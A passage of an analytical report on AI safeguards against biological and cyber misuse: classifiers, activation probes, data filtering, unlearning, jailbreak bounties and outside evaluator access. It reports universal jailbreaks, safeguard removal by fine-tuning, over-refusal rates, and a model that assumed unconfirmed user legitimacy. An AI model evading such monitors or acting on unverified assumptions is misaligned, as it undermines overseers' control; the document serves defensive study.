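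The subject matter also differs. The protein models could not readily infer one virus family from the others, so what the filter removed stayed missing until someone restored it. Text about dangerous biology overlaps with textbooks, review articles and ordinary laboratory advice. A large language model could reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from these sources, which would lower k.

### What small models leave out

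The scaling studies mostly measured how well models predict text. Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, but they scored the probability a model assigned to the right answer, because small models often do little better than guessing. Frontier systems can reason at length before answering, search the web, run code and work on a task for hours. A safeguard that leaves a small model without hazardous knowledge might be much less effective on a system that can look that knowledge up.

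The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions when the prompt included a relevant abstract, but this only required finding the answer in a paragraph. A frontier system could collect dozens of papers, compare them and identify missing steps. A model with 7 billion parameters is too weak to show how much that would help an attacker.

Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful even then. A model must reason at length to work out what it was never taught, which gives a classifier that monitors this reasoning many more chances to detect a dangerous request. This is a good argument for filtering the training data of closed models, but it hardly applies to open-weight models, because users can run them without the classifier.

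Small experiments also usually leave out most of the training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or training on human feedback would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules. If such training mixed the subjects together again, deleting a module from a finished chatbot would remove less knowledge than it did in their experiments.

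Results from small open models apply better to open-weight releases than to closed services. The experiments test safeguards in the weights, which are the only ones an attacker faces after downloading a model, whereas a closed service has others around the model. Ten examples of general biology can undo RMU in a small model, so a company running a closed service should not rely on RMU alone, but this does not show that its whole system would fail.

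### Direct tests near the frontier

Researchers have to extrapolate less when they study models close to the frontier, and the best open-weight models are now fairly close. They have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of capability.

The gap can be larger for particular skills. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. The gap also varies with the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

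There is less evidence on biology, though the SaferAI comparison that The Next Web reported also put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind. None of these comparisons includes unreleased closed models.

A lag of a few months is small enough that researchers can test many safeguards directly on open-weight models. With enough hardware, a research group can remove a model's refusals, or apply an unlearning method and measure how much text restores the knowledge. It can also give the model search and coding tools and observe how the safeguard behaves during a long task. Open-weight models can already do demanding work of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update.

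Pretraining filters are a different matter, because a downloaded model has no matching twin to compare it with, however capable it is. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, with about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters would then need

6 × 500 billion × 10 trillion = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

or about 10,000 times as much computing as GRAM's largest model. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, that would cost about $100 million, and the experiment would need two such models.

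A pair with 50 billion parameters would cost about $2 million, roughly four times the contract that paid for pretraining the *Deep Ignorance* models, so a government institute could probably afford it. The pair would show whether the trends in GRAM and DETER continue over another tenfold increase in size, and no one would have to release a frontier model's weights.

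## What have closed laboratories achieved without releasing weights?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private, and all three have built safeguards for those models. Their results give some idea of how far safeguard research can go without public weights, though the companies' researchers could also read the work on open models and use its benchmarks. The results also show which problems the companies worked on when they had private weights and plenty of money.

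### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented safeguard screens conversations from outside the main model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what the model may discuss. The rules permit explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The team turns the rules into classifiers in four steps:

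1. A helpful-only version of Claude writes requests and answers for every category on the list.
2. Language models translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The team adds harmless text so that the classifiers learn not to block too much.
4. They fine-tune two language models on the result. One screens the user's request. The other reads the answer as Claude produces it and can stop it partway through.

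When a new threat appears, the company can revise the rules and generate new examples, without collecting dangerous conversations by hand.

The tests were meant to find universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. These matter most for novices, who would need help at many stages of a weapons project. If a project required ten detailed answers and an attack obtained each one 60% of the time, it would obtain all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a similar calculation, but it makes partial jailbreaks look safer than they are, because an attacker can try again or find the missing steps elsewhere.

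For the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. None of the participants' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. But the prototype they tested also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

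An updated version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The classifiers also stopped far more attacks than refusal training did. On a sample of prompts from the first test, about 16% of attacks succeeded against a helpful-only model, 14% against a model with refusal training, and 0.5% once both classifiers were added.

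In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people got past at least one question and spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four answered all eight without needing Claude's weights, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have, told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the public found a universal jailbreak in days, while the paid testers had found none in two months against a different system.

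### Reading the model's own activations

Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of compute. A probe needs much less because it reuses activations the main model already computes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with biological weapons. Simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size and added almost no compute. The team had not yet tested the probes against direct attacks.

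Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a probe into a full system. At each token t, the probe computes

score(t) = w · h(t) + b

where h(t) is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns in training. A high score suggests harm. The team averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole conversation, while a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust innocent openings. The team therefore weights each position by how harmful the probe already thinks it is:

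weight(t) = exp(score(t)) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all positions

If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm.

In the finished system, the probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier evaluates the request and the answer together, which makes coded language easier to recognise. The system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Anthropic compared this system with three earlier designs, counting an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

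| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

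The saving in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop reported in Anthropic's summary. That figure compares 0.38% with 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study of a different system. Within the new paper, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third, and two of the designs refused less. Biologists probably see more refusals than the average user, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

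The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. If the rate had been the same as the first system's, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No one found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort.

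Other companies now use similar monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has put such probes into Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. Sending only the cases with uncertain probe results to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the new methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

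OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers for two of the three GPT-5.6 models, which can intervene while the model is still answering. OpenAI treats all three models as having High biological and chemical capability. It also used over 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Pretraining one of the open-weight *Deep Ignorance* models took under 16,000 chip-hours. Even allowing for the faster chips used in that pretraining, OpenAI's search took more than ten times as much computing.

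### A classifier for secret knowledge

A developer may need to block information that it isn't allowed to see. Anthropic faced this problem with nuclear weapons and worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear arsenal. The agency could not share its secrets, and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations.

NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They shared the list at a level of secrecy that let the company use it. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and generated hundreds of synthetic prompts to test it. The agency checked whether the classifier's results were correct, and they repeated the process.

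The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its accuracy was 96.2%, which implies roughly 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so the false-alarm rate matters much more in use than in this test. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of them.

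The classifier produced some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. It flagged discussions of news from the Middle East, which a second tool identified as harmless after summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

The same approach could work for biology, where governments also hold information they do not want to publish. Public weights would have contributed little to the earlier work, because the scarce resource was the agency's expertise.

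### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In August 2025, the month *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Anthropic published its own test of pretraining data filtering. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with suitable instructions, was the most accurate on synthetic documents but cost too much to run on the whole training set. A much smaller fine-tuned model was almost as good, so the team used that.

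They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of examples. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the reduction relative to chance was

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model did not get significantly worse at prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology, although the mathematics results were noisy.

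The 33% reduction is a drop of under three points because the unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose. For comparison, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got 53% on WMDP's biology questions, though the two teams used different questions and formats. In several later experiments, filtering removed more from larger models, so Anthropic's result may understate the method's effect on a full-sized Claude.

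The post also reports that when the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet recheck what the small model flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's WMDP score instead of lowering it. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents on which Sonnet had done best. Knowing this could save another developer an expensive training run.

| | Chen and colleagues | *Deep Ignorance* |
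|---|---|---|
| Model size | "Medium" | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Training text | Not named | Named public collections |
| Filter | Described | Described, with code |
| Models released | None | 18, including the unfiltered twin |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | Left to future work | Tested for up to 10,000 steps |

Outsiders can check the logic of Anthropic's experiment but not its scores. With the open models, by contrast, they can rerun the tests, look for knowledge the tests missed, and try attacks the original team didn't think of. Anthropic could have allowed much of this without releasing a product, since its test models knew so little about the subject.

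### Where the ideas came from

The companies ran nearly all of these experiments on their own models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses Google's open-weight Gemma 3 only to illustrate how much computation a probe requires. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Gemma's dimensions are public, while Anthropic keeps those of its own models secret.

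Research on open models also influenced the companies indirectly. Chen and colleagues explain their choice of filtering by citing work on open-weight models by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues, which had shown that unlearning leaves much of the knowledge in place. Without those results, Anthropic might have spent longer on unlearning, or found the same faults itself. Kramár and colleagues credit one of their baseline probe designs to the circuit-breaker paper, whose experiments used Mistral and Llama. Both Anthropic and the *Deep Ignorance* team used WMDP to measure the effect of filtering.

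Researchers also brought ideas from their earlier work to closed laboratories. Bilal Chughtai, who helped attack RMU in 2024, co-wrote Google's probe paper with six others. Anjali Gopal, who led the 2023 hackathon on the 1918 influenza virus, worked on both Constitutional Classifiers and Anthropic's filtering study.

None of this proves that the companies needed open weights. Linear probes date back to at least 2016, before modern chatbots, and a company can always study its own model's activations. Public data may have mattered more directly. Anthropic set its classifiers' thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that a ban on releasing weights would not affect.

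Open-weight developers have also used ideas from the closed companies. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, trained a monitor for cyberattacks with a variant of Anthropic's weighted loss and compared its design with ones similar to Google's and OpenAI's. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that the monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. They labelled each passage separately, which helped the monitor locate harm within a conversation. They leave biological weapons to future work.

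University groups and independent researchers can build on the companies' papers too, as long as they have a model whose activations they can read. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained harm-detecting probes entirely on Llama 3.1 8B. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) cites both of Anthropic's probe studies, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported three of its authors. When a company publishes a method but keeps its model private, outsiders therefore need someone else's open weights to improve the method.

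### What the companies had reason to study

Closed laboratories are ahead on safeguards around a model, only partly because their weights are private. They can also measure false alarms on millions of real conversations and pay hundreds of people to attack a system. Their commercial and safety interests partly coincide, because a classifier that refuses less and costs less helps them sell the model.

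That incentive is weaker for safeguards that have to keep working after the weights are released. Companies have some reasons to care about resistance to fine-tuning, since customers may fine-tune a hosted model and someone may steal the weights. But a company can inspect customers' training data and screen the resulting model, and it may prefer to spend its money on preventing theft.

Success with classifiers does not fill this gap. Reflection's monitor reduced the success rate of recorded attacks on Beam from 8.27% to an estimated 0.56%, but that reduction applies only when people use Beam through a service that runs the monitor.

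The companies also choose what to publish. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gave illustrative figures for the computation their probes require because the true figures would have revealed the model's architecture, which they could not disclose "for commercial reasons". Sharma and colleagues omitted some details of their classifiers for security, which is easier to defend because those details could help an attacker. Anthropic planned to share its approach to nuclear safeguards through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would help other large developers more than universities.

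Still, Anthropic published many unflattering results, including the 44% refusal rate, the successful public jailbreak and the filter that backfired. Outsiders know about these failures because the company chose to report them, and they can't tell how many others it left out.

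## Can controlled research access replace open weights?

Structured access, or controlled research access to closed models, should let outsiders check a company's claims for themselves. Companies have tried several versions, and in late 2026 two began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. These arrangements have produced useful evidence about what closed models can do, but so far they have done little for the kind of work researchers did on open weights, which mostly involved taking safeguards apart.

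### The research API

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what minimum access researchers need. They sorted access into five kinds: sampling text from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information such as the training data. They then examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers.

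Only six of the papers relied entirely on an API. Five of them evaluated models' behaviour, and none were among the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability. The sample began with papers from five AI organisations, so it overstates how often safety researchers can study an employer's private model. Among the 18 academic papers, ten used only open models and five used only an API.

Seven interviewees, all academics, said that whether a project happened at all often depended on access. One needed to fine-tune a very capable model and could not use the largest open ones either, because of the cost and complexity. Missing information also caused mistakes. One researcher attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had probably never had such training.

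Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies build a "research API" for trusted researchers. It would offer token probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and clear information about how the company trained them. This would remove many of the uncertainties that make closed models hard to study. But the core features did not include the model's internal activations, which researchers would need to see how a safeguard works as well as measure its effects.

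The list of possible kinds of access suggests a way to go further. The company could run a researcher's code on its own servers and return only the result, which would let the researcher train a probe on a model's activations without seeing them.

### Three levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need access to more than a model's text. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on that argument. Stephen Casper, who led the 2026 review of open-weight safeguards, worked on both papers. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, and what they find depends heavily on their skill at prompting. Text-only tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and jailbreaks. They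 can miss hidden knowledge too, as happened with RMU's low WMDP scores.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to study it, and combine them into three levels. They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

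| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, visible reasoning, a helpful-only version, and filters that testers can switch off | Also unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Also activations, gradients and fine-tuning with the researcher's own objective |
| Information | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, list of safeguards | Also detailed methods of the company's own tests | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
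| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Documentation, access to a model's internals, and time to study them can't fully substitute for one another. An evaluator who has complete documentation but can't see the model's internals may still miss a backdoor, and one who gets access to activations for only a week may not have time to use them.

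Companies have often fallen short of even the lowest level. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator was more than two weeks, and another said more than three. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer level 2 now. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried level 3 on a closed model.

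For research on biological safeguards, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most, because it adds fine-tuning.

### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Those dates include six weekdays, less than a third of the 20 in the EU code. OpenAI switched off the interface's biological content filter, but the models still refused some requests.

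The newer version answered every question on the Virology Capabilities Test, so refusals did not affect its score of 52.0%, which beat all the experts who had taken the test. On nine tasks that required protein-design software, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Refusals also made it difficult for three experienced biologists, who spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models, to find the limits of the models' knowledge. The newer version sometimes declined a task and then did part of it anyway.

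A helpful-only version would have avoided most of this. Level 1, the lowest level of access, includes such a version, so SecureBio's access fell short of that level in both depth and time. SecureBio also did not systematically try to jailbreak the models, and says it is uncertain whether their safeguards would stop a determined user. Its assessment is therefore better evidence of GPT-5.5's knowledge than of the strength of OpenAI's safeguards.

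Still, no open-weight model could have replaced GPT-5.5 in this test. Research on open weights shows how safeguards work and fail in general, but deciding whether to release a particular closed model requires testing that model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside the company it evaluates, with the company's equipment and some of its internal information. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

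When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR had API access for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary.

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say where the redactions mattered, and criticise Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the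 company's early-warning threshold.

Both reports are about AI speeding up AI research, not biology. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire taking part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

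Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which comes closest to level 3. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Arrangement | Depth | Duration | Publication | Biology in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | Prompts, with the biological filter off | 2–9 April 2026 | Published its own report | Yes |
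| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Prompts with visible reasoning, plus internal test scores | 10 business days | Anthropic could edit the summary | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools and data | Announced October 2026 | No veto, but redactions | Not in the first reports |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Four months | Two reports, with redactions | No |
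| Transluce inside OpenAI | A few models with visible reasoning, plus selected internal tests | Six weeks from early December | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | No |

The last column has a gap because companies began to embed evaluators largely out of concern about losing control of their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before release. A customer who wants help with a biological weapon can get it only after release, so tests on the finished model are more useful against that threat.

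An embedded biologist could still check whether the company's helpful-only version was as capable as the company could make it, or read test transcripts that are too hazardous to share outside the company.

### Shared facilities and vetted biologists

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American facility, lets many groups study model activations remotely. This is the kind of access that Goodfire has had to negotiate, but the facility provides it only for open-weight models. If developers stopped releasing weights, its users would have to keep studying older models. A developer of closed models could offer the same service on its own servers without the weights leaving the company.

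Vetted access for biomedical researchers solves a different problem. A company checks a biologist's identity and institution, then relaxes its filters for that person. This could be useful because a company can check an identity far better than a model can judge a claim in a prompt. In SecureBio's test, one model offered to help if the user's goal was legitimate, then continued as though the user had confirmed that it was. With a method such as GRAM, the company could also keep the virology modules for approved users and serve everyone else a model without them.

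Controlled access gives an approved biologist a better tool, but it doesn't let them examine the model's internals. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay on the growing gap between what company staff and outsiders can use, argues that safety researchers also need strong models as tools, because AI could do much of their work. Controlled access can meet that need without anyone releasing weights.

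### Five experiments

The table shows how far each arrangement would support five typical experiments. Level 2 roughly covers what a research API would offer.

| Experiment | Vetted biologist | SecureBio's access | Level 2 | Level 3 | Embedded team | Shared facility for open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal study: find and erase a direction in the activations | No | No | No | Yes | If the company agrees | Yes |
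| Unlearning retest: try to bring back removed knowledge | No | Only by prompting | Mostly | Yes | If the company agrees | Without changing weights |
| Fine-tuning test: measure how much training undoes a safeguard | No | No | Yes | Yes | If the company agrees | No |
| Filtering run: train matched models with and without a filter | No | No | No | No | Only if the company trains both | No |
| Capability evaluation: measure what a model can do | Partly | Yes, where the model doesn't refuse | Yes | Yes | If the company agrees | Yes, for open models |

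Level 3 would permit a refusal study on one company's model. To repeat the study across many closed models, as Arditi and colleagues did with open ones, a team would have to negotiate with each developer.

To retest an unlearning method, researchers would also need the company to provide the model from both before and after unlearning. Level 2 access would then be enough for the kind of fine-tuning attack that exposed RMU's weakness. An attack that erases directions in the activations would require level 3.

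The filtering run is the hardest to accommodate, because the company may never have trained an unfiltered version of the model for comparison. At level 3, evaluators could partly make up for this by running controlled searches of the training data and getting estimates of how much dual-use text got past a filter. Such a search might explain why OpenAI's filter made so little difference to gpt-oss.

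### Objections and replies

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses whom to admit. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which makes refusals visible but doesn't reverse them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who objects to the narrow scopes and the lack of access to internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

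Qualified evaluators would be in a stronger position if the law gave them a right of access and barred companies from suing them or cutting them off over an unwelcome finding. The EU code already goes some way towards a right of access, but it binds only the companies that sign it and does not define "appropriate" access precisely.

Redaction is harder to judge because some of it is necessary in biology, where a test transcript may contain information that nobody should publish. But Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence protected commercial secrets, and readers can't check a conclusion when its main evidence is missing. One remedy is to give the unredacted version to someone who can check it for them. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the same board committee, though a government institute would be more independent.

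The EU code's 20 business days would be an improvement on a week, but that is still short by research standards. Outsiders took months to break RMU, and because the model stayed online, they could return to it whenever they had a new idea.

Open weights also make it easy to repeat a test, which is much harder on a pre-release version that only one evaluator has seen. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told reporters that repeatable tests matter alongside access. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce makes the problem worse by barring Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A company could fix much of this by keeping each tested version available to other approved groups for several years. That would take some computing and staff time but would not expose the weights.

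Companies have reasons to be cautious about research access. Token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and deeper access might help someone reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think secure facilities can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as staff screening, on-site reading rooms and expiring accounts. Cryptographic tools could one day let outsiders test a model without seeing anything confidential, but they are still too inefficient and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

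Small research groups could lose the most if controlled access replaced open weights. A company can host a few teams of six, and it will tend to pick organisations it already knows. Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who gets access to which systems. These institutes already get more access than most outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the British and American institutes test several versions of their safeguards and have shared details of how the safeguards work, including known weaknesses. An institute could invite university groups to propose experiments and run the best ones in a secure facility, much as observatories allocate telescope time.

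Controlled access through an American or British institute would help a small British university more than a Chinese one. Chinese organisations do much of the research that needs weights, but the institute would probably not let many of them experiment on the internals of a frontier model.

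## How have governments counted the research benefits?

A government that restricted open weights, or required controlled access instead, would need some idea of how much research it was giving up. The US government had an early chance to find out in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of releasing the weights of powerful models. The department gave the work to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), its agency that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA (2024) asked for public comments in February and received 332. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), published that July, concludes that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommends monitoring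 in the meantime.

### What NTIA counted

NTIA considered only marginal effects, and it applied this limit to benefits as well as risks. A benefit had to pass three comparisons:

- It had to be larger with open weights than with closed models.
- It had to be larger than the benefit from other technologies or from smaller AI models.
- It had to come from future releases, over and above the weights already public.

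Safeguard research would find this test hard to pass. The order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA treated those under 10 billion as out of scope. But researchers have tested most unlearning methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, usually ones that were already public. On a strict reading, that work does not strengthen the case for releasing a larger model. NTIA did not apply the rule strictly to either benefits or risks. It counted a small cyber-defence model among the benefits and discussed biological design tools of any size among the risks. It also did not apply the three comparisons to any particular line of safety research.

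NTIA described the research benefit in general terms. It said open weights let universities, nonprofits and individuals take part in safety research on topics such as interpretability and finding vulnerabilities. It also said they let outsiders check a developer's claims, and it considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing. It noted that researchers also need computing power and training data, which may limit the benefit. It did not estimate how many studies depend on weights or how much those studies matter, and it called quantifying the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult".

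NTIA accepted that open weights could make a model's help with biological weapons easier to obtain and pass on. But it stated that no model at the time, open or closed, helped more than information already on the internet. Its notes in this part repeatedly cite one red-team study by RAND, a research organisation. NTIA added that designing a weapon may not be the hardest step, since someone still has to make it in a laboratory. Its statement about current models is now out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

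NTIA rarely connects its discussion of research benefits to its discussion of biological risk. Among the public-safety benefits, it gives cyber defence its own heading, with examples of defensive tools built on open models, but it has no heading for biological defence. The WMDP paper appears only in a note to the remark that little was known about how well different safeguards work. NTIA also cites a paper by a team that removed a Llama 2 model's safety features for under $200. It uses both papers to explain the risk and does not count either as an example of research that open weights made possible.

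NTIA made a strong argument that banning the release of weights would cut off much of the research that could show whether a ban was justified, because most studies of what models can do use models that have already been released. It acknowledged that such studies may reveal a danger only after anyone can download the model.

### What the public comments added

The most specific evidence came from EleutherAI, which quoted a paper on how language models memorise their training data. The researchers, from Google and elsewhere, wrote that their work would have been impossible without EleutherAI's open dataset and models. This is better evidence than a general statement that openness helps, because it concerns a specific study and what that study needed. However, the study needed the training data as well as the weights, and it was not about biology.

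CSET told NTIA that more work was needed to determine which kinds of research open weights enable, and the following year it published its count of 258 papers that needed open weights. It also pointed out that most biological design tools are open models from academic laboratories. Many of these laboratories don't have the time, money or equipment to run a controlled service, so a restriction would impose hosting costs on the laboratories even if it didn't stop any experiments outright.

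The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worried more about the same tools. Within a month of the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, someone had fine-tuned it on data from a class of viruses that infect humans. But the center knew of no published study measuring how much such a tool would help someone design a weapon, so the evidence was thin on the risk as well as the benefit.

In its comment, RAND wrote that publishing weights can aid safety research but that structured access could provide many of the same benefits with less risk. Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, made a similar point about independent evaluation. NTIA mentioned these views in a note but did not compare publishing weights with structured access. It did recommend helping independent researchers get access to some closed models, mainly because those models' capabilities indicate what open models will soon be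 able to do.

### A decision rule with one side measured

Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and consider acting once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. Applying this rule requires some measure of both. Each risk would have its own indicators, thresholds and possible responses. For benefits, NTIA asked only that officials consider indicators when the balance of risk and benefit is important, but it didn't propose any benefit indicators.

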